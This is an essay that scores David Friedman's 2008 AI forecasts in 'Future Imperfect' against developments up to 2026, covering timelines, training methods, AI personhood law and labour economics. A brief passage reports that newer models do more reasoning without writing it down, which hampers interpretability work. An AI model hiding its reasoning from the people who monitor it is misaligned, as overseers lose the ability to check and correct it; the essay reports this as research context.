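# David Friedman's AI forecasts in "Future Imperfect" (2008), scored in 2026

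## What the book set out to do and how its forecasts can be scored

*Future Imperfect* is a book by the American economist David D. Friedman about technologies that might remake law, business and private life within a few decades. Cambridge University Press published it on 21 July 2008. Its subjects include artificial intelligence, encryption, surveillance, biotechnology, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms) and virtual reality.

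Friedman has a doctorate in physics from the University of Chicago, has taught economics at UCLA and elsewhere, and was a law professor at Santa Clara University in California when the book came out, according to his Independent Institute biography, *David D. Friedman*. He is also a libertarian, known for *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), and the son of the economist Milton Friedman. He was not a specialist in AI. His politics shape the book, which spends little time on what governments should prevent. His reason, quoted on the Cato Institute's *Future Imperfect* page for a forum on the book, was that "If it can be done, it will be done." He was interested in how people would adapt.

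The book grew out of a seminar at Santa Clara's law school, which Friedman (2002) describes in the introduction to a manuscript of *Future Imperfect*. Each Thursday the class took up a technology that he was willing to argue, for a week at least, would revolutionize the world. By Sunday the students had emailed him the legal problems it would raise, on Tuesday they discussed what to do about them, and the next Thursday they moved on to another technology. The published chapters tend to follow a similar approach, in which Friedman assumes that a technology works and then asks what problems it would cause.

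*Future Imperfect* (2008) has 22 chapters in six parts: a prologue, privacy and technology, doing business online, crime and control, biotechnologies, and "The Real Science Fiction". The AI chapter, "Dangerous Company", is chapter 19, in the last part, and takes up six pages (275 to 280) of a book of about 350. Friedman discusses software that listens to telephone calls or recognizes faces earlier in the book, as a matter of policing and surveillance. Most of what he had to say about the AI of the following twenty years is therefore outside the AI chapter.

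Reviewers mostly liked the book. The science fiction writer Gregory Benford, in *Choosing our own future* for the libertarian magazine Reason, wrote that Friedman "excels at projecting what will happen" when new technologies meet the courts, and devoted much of his review to cameras and privacy. The publisher's page for the book, *Future Imperfect* (2008), quotes Lew McCreary of Harvard Business Review, who thought Friedman "honest enough not to claim to be a seer". Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, was the least enthusiastic. In *Embracing uncertainty* (2009), published in Issues in Science and Technology, he praised Friedman's clarity and respect for uncertainty and thought he was best on computing and the internet, but called his treatment of risk uneven. Oye does not mention AI, which suggests that it seemed a small part of the book in 2009.

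### The draft of 2002 and the book of 2008

Friedman wrote the book largely in public. The manuscript with the seminar story is a full draft dated 13 April 2002. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Future Imperfect* (2004) reported that he had put a draft online and wanted comments. After publication, he said in the Serious Science talk *Freedom and Technology* that anyone could read the book free on his web page.

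In the 2002 and 2004 drafts, Friedman wrote that each week's technology "will revolutionize the world". In the published opening chapter, *Introduction* (Friedman, 2008), he changed "will" to "could". He also revised a joke about a politician's poor foresight. In the 2002 draft, and in the online text that a blogger quoted in *Future Imperfect* (2007), horses starve for lack of hay. In the 2008 version, horse manure blocks the streets instead.

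The AI chapter opens almost identically in the 2002 draft and the 2008 book. In the draft, Friedman writes that we do not know "with any confidence" what consciousness is, and Friedman (2008), in *Dangerous Company*, changes this to "with much confidence". The draft says that a programmed computer "comes closer to acting like the human mind" than anything else we understand, and the book says that it "acts more like a human mind". Neither edit changes a forecast. But the draft was plainly unfinished. Near the end of its AI chapter, Friedman left himself a note in square brackets about a further possibility, computers that are superintelligent but not self-motivated, without working it into a sentence.

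The six-year gap between the draft and the book affects the scoring in two ways. A forecast made in April 2002 deserves more credit than the same forecast made in July 2008, because it was harder to make. It also falls due earlier, since Friedman usually counts forward from the time of writing. In the draft he expects cheap and visually convincing virtual reality through goggles "within a decade, probably less", which made that forecast due in 2012. If he had repeated it unchanged in 2008, it would have been due in 2018, and the first mass-market headsets went on sale between those two years. Each forecast therefore has to be labelled with the date of the text it comes from. A sentence in the draft is good evidence of what Friedman thought in April 2002, but weaker evidence of what he was ready to print in 2008.

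### "Not an attempt at prophecy"

In the draft, Friedman says that the book is "not an attempt at prophecy" and that any of his technologies "may turn out to be a wet firecracker". He thinks some of what the book describes will probably happen, but he does not know which parts. He wants readers to use the possible futures as practice, so that having thought about adapting to ten revolutions gives them a head start on an eleventh that nobody saw coming.

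One reason he gives for this modesty is that one future can prevent another. If runaway nanotechnology destroys the world in 2030, he points out, it also destroys the computers on which people would have developed superintelligence in 2040. In *Interesting Times*, the last chapter of the published book, Friedman (2008) admits that he considered his futures one at a time and that "They will not come that way." He observes that a writer in 1900 might have foreseen rockets, and might have foreseen nuclear explosives, but the balance of terror required both.

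Friedman also limited the draft, with a few exceptions, to about the next thirty years. He describes that as roughly when AI and nanotechnology "begin to matter" and as long enough for technologies he had not noticed to become important. Thirty years from the draft is 2032, and thirty years from the book is 2038, so neither period has ended as of December 2026.

There is a decent case that a book like this can't be scored. A list of possible futures cannot fail as a whole. Jerry Pournelle, a science fiction writer whose endorsement appears on the publisher's page, wrote that the futures would not all happen but that at least one almost certainly would, which is true of any long enough list. Marking each scenario right or wrong also attributes to Friedman a confidence that he disowned in his first pages. And some forecasts fail because people heed them. Oye makes this point in response to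 the joke about manure. A century earlier, manure really did clog the streets of New York and other big cities, and people escaped worse because governments and companies put money into trams, subways, railways and cars. Friedman wrote to help people adapt, so if a danger he described never arrives, he may have misjudged it or somebody may have dealt with it.

Friedman says that he does not know which revolution will come, but he is much less hesitant about how each one would work, what it would cost and what would follow from it, and those claims can be checked. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a review of well-known forecasts in the field, treats every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including conditional statements, on the ground that anyone who believes it expects a different future from someone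 who does not. The paper draws three predictions even from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about whether a computer that handles Chinese perfectly would understand any of it. One is that a project using brain-like parts should, other things equal, beat one that only copies what the mind does.

They also caution that extracting a testable claim from a looser argument often shows how little the argument ruled out. This applies to Friedman more than to most forecasters. Their example is a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof still allows for a machine that beats every human at everything a human will ever meet, even though it sounds like a decisive argument against AI.

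On balance, it makes sense to score single claims in *Future Imperfect*, such as "computers will do the listening", but not the book as a whole. An overall percentage would mean very little, since it would depend on how many claims the scorer divided the text into.

### Four kinds of statement

The AI passages mix statements that commit Friedman to very different degrees.

A flat forecast is a claim that something will happen or become possible, with no condition that is in real doubt. For example, Friedman argues in the draft that the main cost of a wiretap is the labor of listening, and that a computer can do the listening as dictation software improves. This is a flat forecast because he takes the improvement for granted, even though the sentence is grammatically conditional.

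A conditional forecast is a prediction that applies only if something else happens first. Friedman writes that if computers match people in thirty years and keep improving at the same rate, then in forty years they will be to us roughly what we are to chimpanzees. Nobody can judge that forecast right or wrong until its condition is met.

Estimates that Friedman borrowed from others are harder to score. The thirty years in that forecast come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Friedman reasons from them with the words "Suppose he is correct." If the date proves wrong, the error is mainly Kurzweil's. But when Friedman explains why he stops at thirty years, he says in his own voice that this is about when AI begins to matter, so he is accountable for the estimate there.

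Friedman also raises some questions without predicting an answer, such as whether a computer can vote or whether killing one is murder. We can check whether lawmakers later took up these questions, but that would test his ability to spot problems rather than to predict outcomes.

Armstrong and colleagues also sort AI predictions into four types, but they divide them differently. Their timelines and outcomes are close to flat forecasts. Their scenarios and plans are both conditional forecasts, where a plan is a claim that a particular method would succeed if someone tried it. Their example of a plan is building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan, one of the routes to machine intelligence that Friedman describes. Their last type, issues and metastatements, covers claims about problems with whole approaches or about the field in general. Friedman's open questions have no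 true counterpart there, because even a metastatement must be a claim that could be false.

They also have no type for borrowed estimates. They deal with authority separately, by asking whether a prediction is based on a causal model, an extrapolated trend, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, expert judgement or non-expert judgement. Friedman is a non-expert who relies on Kurzweil, whom they count as an expert, and on the trend known as Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power. They would give him no credit for his eminence in other fields, so his claims have to be judged on the reasoning he gives. He usually gives some in the AI chapter.

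### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | Events up to December 2026 match the claim in substance, and by the date, if Friedman gave one |
| Partly borne out | One part of the claim came true and another did not, or the thing arrived clearly late or in a weaker form |
| Wrong | The date passed without the event, or events went the other way |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead, or the condition has not been met and still could be |
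| Cannot be scored | No observable event would count for or against the claim |

Friedman set himself a limit of about thirty years, so an undated claim from the draft has until roughly 2032 to come true. In 2026 it counts as wrong only if something has happened that contradicts it, not merely because the event hasn't happened yet. Forecasts that say "may" or "could" get less credit when right, and a smaller penalty when wrong, than forecasts that say "will".

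The verdicts still depend on who does the scoring. Armstrong and colleagues broke Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order, allowing two years' grace on the date. Of the 531 assessments returned, 27 percent were "true", 15 percent "weakly true", 14 percent "weakly false" and 32 percent "false"; the volunteers could not classify 11 percent. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, which is too far above the volunteers' results for a few borderline cases to explain the difference.

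Hindsight is the hardest bias to remove. It makes some of what Friedman wrote in 2002 seem obvious, though it was not obvious then, and it makes other passages seem prophetic when they only describe what already existed. He gets no credit for mentioning cameras on lamp posts, for example, because he says himself that they are already appearing. Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging a claim by what people knew when its author made it, and by the words written at the time, whatever the author said later. Friedman kept retelling the story, so the first version is the one to score. In the draft he wrote of chimpanzees, forty years off, but in the later talk he changed them to gerbils, forty or fifty years off and counted from a later starting point.

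The other danger is selective scoring. Friedman touched on so many technologies that a biased reader could fill a page with only his successes or only his failures without misquoting him. When the programmer Dan Luu scored futurists, he took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he could not choose them for their results. That safeguard doesn't work for a single author, so this report instead gives a verdict on every checkable claim in the AI passages, including the dull ones and those Friedman made in passing.

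## Human-level AI: the date, the route and what follows

"Dangerous Company" is mostly one argument with four premises: the mind is a program that runs on the brain, computers will become as powerful as brains, somebody will find a way to produce the program, and computers will keep improving after that. If all four hold, Friedman concludes, people will soon be to machines roughly what chimpanzees are to people. In the 2008 text, which he quotes in a later Substack essay, he added "perhaps gerbils" and hoped that "our new masters like pets".

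Others had already said much of this. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, and treated the software as the open question. Friedman mainly adds a list of ways out: people may have immaterial souls, computing may hit a limit, or people may merge with the machines.

### The mind as software

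Friedman calls this premise a conjecture. It requires only that a computer could reproduce what the brain does, so the objection that brains are built nothing like digital computers does not refute it. Neurons fire in brief pulses and then have to recover, and nobody has found anything in the brain that looks like a stored list of instructions. These differences are a good reason not to think of the brain as a desktop machine.

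Friedman allows that consciousness may be an immaterial soul: "It isn't how I would bet, but it could still be true." No observation has yet settled the question, so the premise cannot be scored.

The premise that minds are software also matters less than Friedman thought. To outthink people, computers only have to get the same results, by whatever means. A large language model is not a copy of anybody's mind, and its builders never had to decide whether minds are software. If people have immaterial souls, machines might never be conscious, but they could still prove theorems. Of the methods Friedman describes, only uploading really depends on the premise.

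### Thirty years, borrowed twice

Friedman borrowed his estimate of "about thirty years" from Kurzweil. That period ends in 2032 if counted from the draft and in 2038 if counted from the book. Kurzweil's own date, which he gave in 1999, is 2029. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that events had matched his schedule.

Friedman's source predicted human-level AI in 2029, so "about thirty years" was exact in 1999 and close enough in 2002, when 27 years remained. The 2008 book kept the phrase when only 21 years remained. This moved its forecast to about 2038, nine years later than its source's, apparently because nobody updated the sentence.

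Friedman was too cautious in claiming that AI would "begin to matter" at about the same time. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, twenty years after the draft. In the Substack essay he says that when he wrote the book, machines cleverer than people looked like a problem for his children or grandchildren, and that ChatGPT and similar systems made it more urgent. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives some support for his caution. It says that when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, "not much about the world changed". Still, by December 2026 AI matters, at least in research and software, and 2032 is more than five years off. The forecast was partly borne out, since AI did begin to matter, but well before his date.

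### The hardware

Moore's law, which Friedman took to mean a doubling every year or two, has been borne out. Kurzweil calculates that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. Kurzweil has a thesis to defend, but even if his figure were ten times too high, the doubling time would be about 21 months, still within Friedman's range.

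Processor clock speeds have barely risen since the mid-2000s, and most of the improvement in computing power has come from doing more operations at once. This doesn't help with a calculation in which each step has to wait for the one before it, but it suits neural networks very well, because training one consists largely of multiplications that many chips can do at the same time.

Whether computers have matched the brain is harder to say, since researchers do not agree on how much computing a brain does.

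### Four ways to get the program

In the draft of *Future Imperfect*, Friedman writes that "a computer without software is only an expensive paperweight" and describes four ways of getting the software.

The obvious route is to figure out how thought works and write a program that does it. Early AI researchers tried this, and Friedman reports that even recognizing objects proved surprisingly difficult. Another is to imitate evolution. Programs vary at random, a test scores them, the best survive, and the cycle repeats very many times. A third is to copy the workings of a generic human brain in silicon. Friedman observes that a brain starts with only the information in the DNA of one fertilized cell, so it must largely program itself, and a copy might also "wake up and learn to think". The last is uploading, which would need sensors that could record the connections and state of every neuron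 in one person's brain.

Nobody built large language models in any of these ways, although the method has something in common with evolution. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. The network is given a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training procedure measures the error, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced it, and makes all these changes at once. It repeats this over a large part of what people have written.

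Friedman's recipe also has a test, a huge number of repetitions and a result that carries over from one round to the next. But evolution tries random changes and keeps the ones that work, which would be hopelessly slow with billions of parameters, whereas training calculates which way to adjust each parameter. Friedman thought the evolutionary method would need powerful computers and "some simple way of judging the intelligence of a program". Predicting text turned out to be a good enough test to begin with. The evolutionary route is the closest of his four to the way language models are trained, and it counts as partly borne out, though it would be too generous to call it a forecast of them.

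The forecasts for the brain-copying routes are not yet due, and nobody has come close to uploading a person. Moravec complained in 1993 that examining a working brain in detail was very tedious, and it is still difficult. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) reports that many complex behaviors have resisted mechanistic explanation.

Friedman also writes that the face recognition software of his day came from "a version of" simulated evolution. This is a claim about 2002 rather than a forecast, and it looks wrong. Eigenfaces, the best-known method of the 1990s, uses statistics to reduce a collection of photographs to a small set of standard patterns, then describes each new face as a mixture of them. Other systems compared measurements of facial features or trained neural networks on examples. Some researchers experimented with evolutionary search,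 but face recognition in general did not come from it. Friedman may have been using "evolution" loosely for any program that improves by trial and error.

### Building without understanding

Friedman argues that "one does not have to understand things to build them", since evolution has no mind and still produced human minds. He is answering the worry that a mind can only understand things simpler than itself, and so could never design its equal.

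The builders of today's AI are in much the same position. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's Claude models used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks' mechanisms, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about eighteen months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic did not design Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better at this than earlier models, but found in testing that it was. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse engineering.

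People can build neural networks much larger than any they understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny networks that researchers at the Alignment Research Center trained to do simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread its early evidence. Friedman's claim is borne out even if Cammarata is right, because engineers built the networks first and are still working out how they function.

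### "Next week. Or next century. Or never"

Friedman returned to the subject in an April 2018 essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine. He agreed with two other contributors that human-level AI was unlikely "in the next decade or two". But one of them, the law professor Ryan Calo, had put it "somewhere between a century and infinity away", and Friedman thought nobody could know that. He cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that became the strongest player of the board game go, as an example of unpredicted progress. According to Friedman, the consensus shortly before had been that a program able to beat a human champion was at least five to ten years away.

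Friedman expected computers as powerful as a brain within a few decades if progress continued. He was much less certain about the program needed for human-level AI, which he said could come "next week. Or next century. Or never."

His "decade or two" ends between 2028 and 2038, so it is not yet due. The wide range was sensible and has held up far better than Calo's century. His division of the problem into hardware and software has held up less well, because training a neural network uses computing power to find a program, so better hardware has also brought better software. Friedman was closer to this in 2002, when he wrote that powerful enough computers might evolve an intelligent program.

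### Can a model trained on human writing surpass people?

After ChatGPT's release, Friedman raised the new doubt that language models may get faster as computers do without getting any smarter. A language model uses human writing to predict how a human would respond. "We do not have a vast corpus of superhuman writing," he writes in the Substack essay.

A forum post, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, develops the same idea ("foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively). It allows that a very capable model might write something like a scientific paper without editing it, which no person can do. But it argues that the model would still be imitating people in the normal human range, and that such abilities will level off at some point. Builders would then have to get the model to imitate somebody cleverer than anyone whose writing it was trained on.

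The weakness in this argument is that human writing is only where a model's training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. The score can come from a proof checker or from running code, neither of which depends on what any person has written. Friedman should have seen this from his own example, AlphaGo, which began by studying human games but became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

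Mathematics is now the clearest test. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so it was a joint achievement, although he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In December an Anthropic model found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Computers have checked both proofs. OpenAI had already announced results on long-standing open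 problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity.

No human had found these proofs before, so no corpus contained them. Friedman's doubt is wrong as a general reason to think that language models can't surpass people, but the penalty is small because he said only that it was "not clear" they would get smarter. A narrower version of the doubt could still be right, because mathematics has unusually reliable ways to check answers. It is less obvious how a model would learn to judge character, for example, better than the people who grade it.

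Agents, which are models that carry out whole tasks on their own, still fail at much ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing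 the code for running finished models.

That second failure is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning needs only a good checker, since people can test code too. It also makes the term "human-level" hard to apply. Friedman wrote as though computers would one day catch up with us, but in 2026 they are far ahead of nearly everyone at some hard things and unreliable at others that a competent engineer does routinely. His date for human-level AI, 2032, has not yet arrived. But AI systems now complete half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, a share that doubled in seven months, so his date looks more cautious than rash.

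### "A hundred times as smart"

Friedman bases the chimpanzee comparison on his calculation that, ten years after computers match us, further doublings will have made them something like a hundred times as smart as we are.

Friedman's arithmetic is sound as a calculation about computers. If their power doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(10/T) in ten years, which is 1,024 when T is one year and 32 when T is two. His hundredfold increase corresponds to a doubling time of eighteen months, near the middle of his range. Kurzweil's figure for computing per dollar would imply an increase of a little under 180 times.

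Friedman assumes, without giving a reason, that a hundred times the computing power would make a machine a hundred times as smart, and there is no unit for measuring smartness. A machine that thought exactly as we do, only a hundred times faster, would do a year's work in less than four days. That would be formidable, but the gap between it and us isn't obviously like the gap between us and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so either a small advantage in hardware makes a very large difference to intelligence, or most of the difference comes from something else, such as wiring or language.

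OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. Agents built on similar models and chips do very well at one kind of task and badly at another, so a single multiplier cannot describe their ability. More computing power has certainly helped to make AI more capable, but nobody has shown that doubling computing power doubles capability. Friedman himself seems to have stopped equating speed with intelligence, since he doubts language models on the grounds that a faster one is not necessarily smarter. The deadline for the whole forecast is 2042 in the draft and 2048 in the book. Whether such machines would be masters, or only very good tools, depends on whether they have purposes of their own.

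### Limits and mergers

Friedman considered two ways a limit to computing might keep AI from surpassing us. Growth might stop before AI reaches human level, or it might stop just as AI gets there, leaving us with "peers but not masters". He found the second hard to believe. The only argument he could see for it was that our species might have run into some fundamental limit on thinking a few hundred thousand years ago. The invariant subspace result is evidence against such a limit, at least in mathematics, because a machine got past a point where human experts had been stuck for decades.

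Growth might also become less dependent on chips. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could speed up work on its own successors, although the company expects bottlenecks to keep the overall pace slower than its measures of activity suggest. Friedman does not include a deliberate slowdown in his list of limits. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down. As of December 2026, neither a natural limit nor a deliberate one has stopped progress, and both remain possible.

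Kurzweil's solution is to merge with machines. Friedman illustrates it with a calculator wired into someone's head, which would make 89,352 times 40,327 "obviously" 3,603,298,104 to that person. If we could also move more useful parts of our thinking to silicon, we would improve as computers do under Moore's law. Kurzweil still expects this to happen, with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045.

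Friedman's forecast that people will connect their brains to computers is not yet due, but his reason for expecting it has weakened. He thought the work leading to advanced AI would probably bring a much better understanding of the brain, and so better connections to it. He says that we should understand enough about thinking "whether by design, evolution, or reverse engineering", but a few pages earlier he had argued that evolution can produce a mind that nobody understands. He was right in the earlier passage, since engineers built today's AI without finding out how people think, and so it has brought us no closer to such connections. In 2026 people hand over a good deal of their thinking to machines, but they do so by typing and talking.

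## Legal status, work and whether AI can be stopped

In the 2002 draft of *Future Imperfect*, Friedman mostly treats an advanced AI as a new kind of person. He mentions the alternative, a very clever machine that wants nothing, only in a bracketed note. He takes that alternative seriously in his later Substack essay, where he writes that he does not understand how people come to have "consciousness, purpose, will", so he can't tell whether advanced software will be a person or "only a very advanced tool".

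A machine could have a purpose without being conscious. AI agents in 2026 can pursue a goal for hours, choosing their own steps and trying something else when one fails. That is purpose in a practical sense, though people supply the goal, and nobody knows whether the agents are conscious. What we owe a machine depends mainly on whether it is conscious, but a program with no feelings could still be as dangerous as an ambitious person, because the danger depends on what it will do to reach its goals. Friedman made no forecast on this to score, but his legal puzzles arise only if the machine is a person, while most of his economics applies only if it is a tool.

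### Saved, copied and switched off

In the draft, Friedman asks whether a computer has legal rights and whether we must keep our promises to it. He then supposes that people eventually reach "what seems the obvious conclusion", that being a person depends on something more fundamental than DNA and that some computers qualify. The harder puzzles come from how these persons would differ from us.

Friedman asks whether turning off an AI program is murder, and whether the answer depends on anyone turning it back on. A human who was turned off completely would be dead, but a program's owner can save its state to disk, turn off the computer and carry on the next day. If the answer does depend on a restart, no court could fix the date of the killing, because the owner could always promise to restart the program next year. The draft gives a human parallel, the case of Thomas Donaldson, who had a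 brain tumor and asked a California court for permission to have his body frozen before the tumor destroyed his brain. He lost. The law had categories for the living and the dead, but none for someone doctors might one day revive.

If a program that is a person copies itself, Friedman's court must decide which copy gets its property, which owes its debts and which to punish for its earlier crimes. Lawyers could handle the debts with joint and several liability, an existing rule that lets a creditor collect the whole debt from any one of the debtors. If everything were divided equally instead, a bankrupt program could make a thousand copies and leave its creditors to pursue each one for a thousandth of the money. Punishment is harder because every copy remembers committing the crime. Punishing only one would let a criminal mostly escape by copying itself afterwards, while punishing them all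 would mean that ten copies serve ten sentences for one offense.

Friedman pictured one program on one very expensive computer. He asked whether the program would own the computer, whether it would have a right to electricity, and whether its creators could save it to disk and start work on the "Mark II version". Large language models don't fit this picture well. A company runs the same parameters on many machines at once, and one user's conversation differs from another's in little except the text. If such a model were a person, it is hard to say whether the person would be the parameters, one running copy or one conversation, so killing it might mean deleting a file or only closing a chat window.

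Anthropic has since made a promise about the Mark II problem. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. Storing the parameters is a cheap precaution, since a saved model can be run again. Making these promises doesn't mean accepting that the models are persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain".

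### A contract with a copy

In Friedman's best puzzle, he offers a human-level AI a computer for a copy of itself, in exchange for the copy working for him twelve hours a day for the next year, for free. The puzzle is whether the agreement binds the copy. Friedman argues that binding it would be slavery, but that if the copy isn't bound, nobody will provide hardware for a second one, at least not without keeping the right to turn it off.

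The copy remembers making the agreement and shares the original's history up to the moment of copying. That is a fairly good reason to hold it to the terms, since we hold people to promises they made last year. But the original gives up nothing. It commits somebody else to 4,380 hours of work, and the copy can't refuse because the deal is made before it exists. The copy does owe its existence to the deal, but children owe theirs to their parents, and parents still may not sell their children's labor.

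Friedman's dilemma is somewhat weaker than he suggests. American courts rarely order anyone to perform personal services, and usually award damages for breach of contract instead. A new copy has no money, so a claim against it is worth little, but the supplier could still be paid without enslaving anyone if the original guaranteed the debt or earned the price of the computer before making the copy. The dilemma holds only for an AI with no savings and no credit, which might well describe the first one. The right to turn the copy off would resemble a lender's right to repossess a car, but using it would kill or suspend the debtor, which raises the question about murder again.

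If AI is a tool, none of this arises. The company that owns the chips runs as many copies as it likes, around the clock, and keeps what they earn. If those programs turn out to be persons, they will have been worse off than the copy in Friedman's example, which had half the day to itself.

### What legislators and judges have decided

American lawmakers have begun to answer Friedman's questions, mostly by denying that an AI can be a person. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022. It also lists Tennessee's as passed, but The Regulatory Review still listed that bill as pending in June 2026.

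Idaho's law denies personhood to animals and features of the environment as well as to AI. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, 2024).

Under *H. B. No. 469*, a bill before the Ohio General Assembly, no AI could own property or bear liability. Whatever an AI produced would go to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The owner or user would answer for any harm, and the developer for defects in the design. The question in "Dangerous Company" of which copy of an AI inherits the money or owes the debts would therefore not arise.

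The bill would also void any marriage to an AI. Friedman's chapter does not consider marriage, but legislators worry about it. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and thought AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

Ohio's bill goes further and declares AI systems "nonsentient", and a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives does much the same. This is a mistake, because consciousness and legal personhood are different. Legislators can give personhood to whatever they like, and have long given it to companies, which nobody thinks are conscious, but whether a machine is conscious is a question of fact that they can't settle by voting. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* makes this distinction and recommends that lawmakers put off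 a lasting decision on personhood as well. Some of Ohio's rules sensibly aim to stop companies from blaming their software, but the liability clauses would do that without a ruling on sentience.

Thaddeus Claggett, the Ohio bill's sponsor, argued that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". In a reply published by News From The States, *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future*, two directors of a research group on citizenship accept that point but still object to the bill. Friedman would not dispute the point either, because he never suggested that a computer could be human, only that it might be a person.

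Courts have dealt with narrower cases, mainly because the computer scientist Stephen Thaler repeatedly named his programs as inventors and authors. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human under American patent law, and another ruled in 2025 that the author of a copyrighted work must be too. The judges in the copyright case relied partly on the wording of the statute, which bases the length of copyright on the author's lifetime and provides for a surviving spouse and heirs. Friedman expected computers to upset these same assumptions about bodies and deaths.

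Friedman's puzzles have held up well as questions. Twenty years after the draft, legislators were writing rules on personhood, and then on property and liability. Nobody has yet had to decide anything about copies. His one near-prediction, that people would reach the "obvious conclusion" and accept some computers as persons, is not yet due because it assumes human-level AI. So far, statutes have moved the law in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review raises the concern that these statutes close the question permanently, but legislatures can repeal them.

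### Ricardo's horses

The AI chapter of the draft does not discuss jobs. Earlier in the manuscript, Friedman says in passing that AI "might well make human beings obsolete", which goes much further than predicting unemployment. He sets out the economics only in the Substack essay, which he published after ChatGPT appeared.

Friedman starts with farming, which fell from about half the American labor force to just over 1 percent in a little more than a century without any apparent effect on overall employment. AI might make a change of that size in a decade, and then many people would be substantially worse off while they looked for other work, though cheaper goods would help them. In his example, a worker takes a job at half his old pay, but everything he buys costs a quarter of what it did, so his real pay doubles.

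Friedman is less optimistic about people who have only their labor to sell. A self-driving truck replaces a driver with capital, so it raises the return on capital and lowers the return on labor. He credits the point to the economist David Ricardo, who added a chapter on machinery to a later edition of his *Principles* to correct what he had come to think was an error. In Ricardo's example, a farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them would produce more if he fed it to horses. The farmer gains, but the men lose unless his income rises enough for him to employ them as well or they find work elsewhere. Friedman adds that since AI replaces skill in particular, it might also narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled wages.

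The half-pay example assumes that "everything" gets cheaper, but better software doesn't make land cheaper. Suppose a share s of the worker's spending goes on things whose prices stay the same, such as the land under his home, and the price of the rest falls to a quarter. What he used to buy now costs s + (1 − s)/4 of its old price. That equals his halved pay when s is one third, so if s is any higher, he can no longer afford what he used to buy. Friedman sees a version of this problem. In his limiting case, where robots do everything, people who own only their labor can't go back to producing things the old way, because they would have to outbid the robots' owners for land and raw materials.

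In that world, he writes, income would come from ownership, "possibly redistributed via political mechanisms". The strongest objection, which Friedman's essay does not answer, is that workers might lose the political power to secure that redistribution. The lawyer and designer Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, quotes the view that democracy rests on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". Workers have this leverage because they can strike and because governments need their taxes. If their work were worth nothing, they would lose it, even if goods were cheap, and would depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners.

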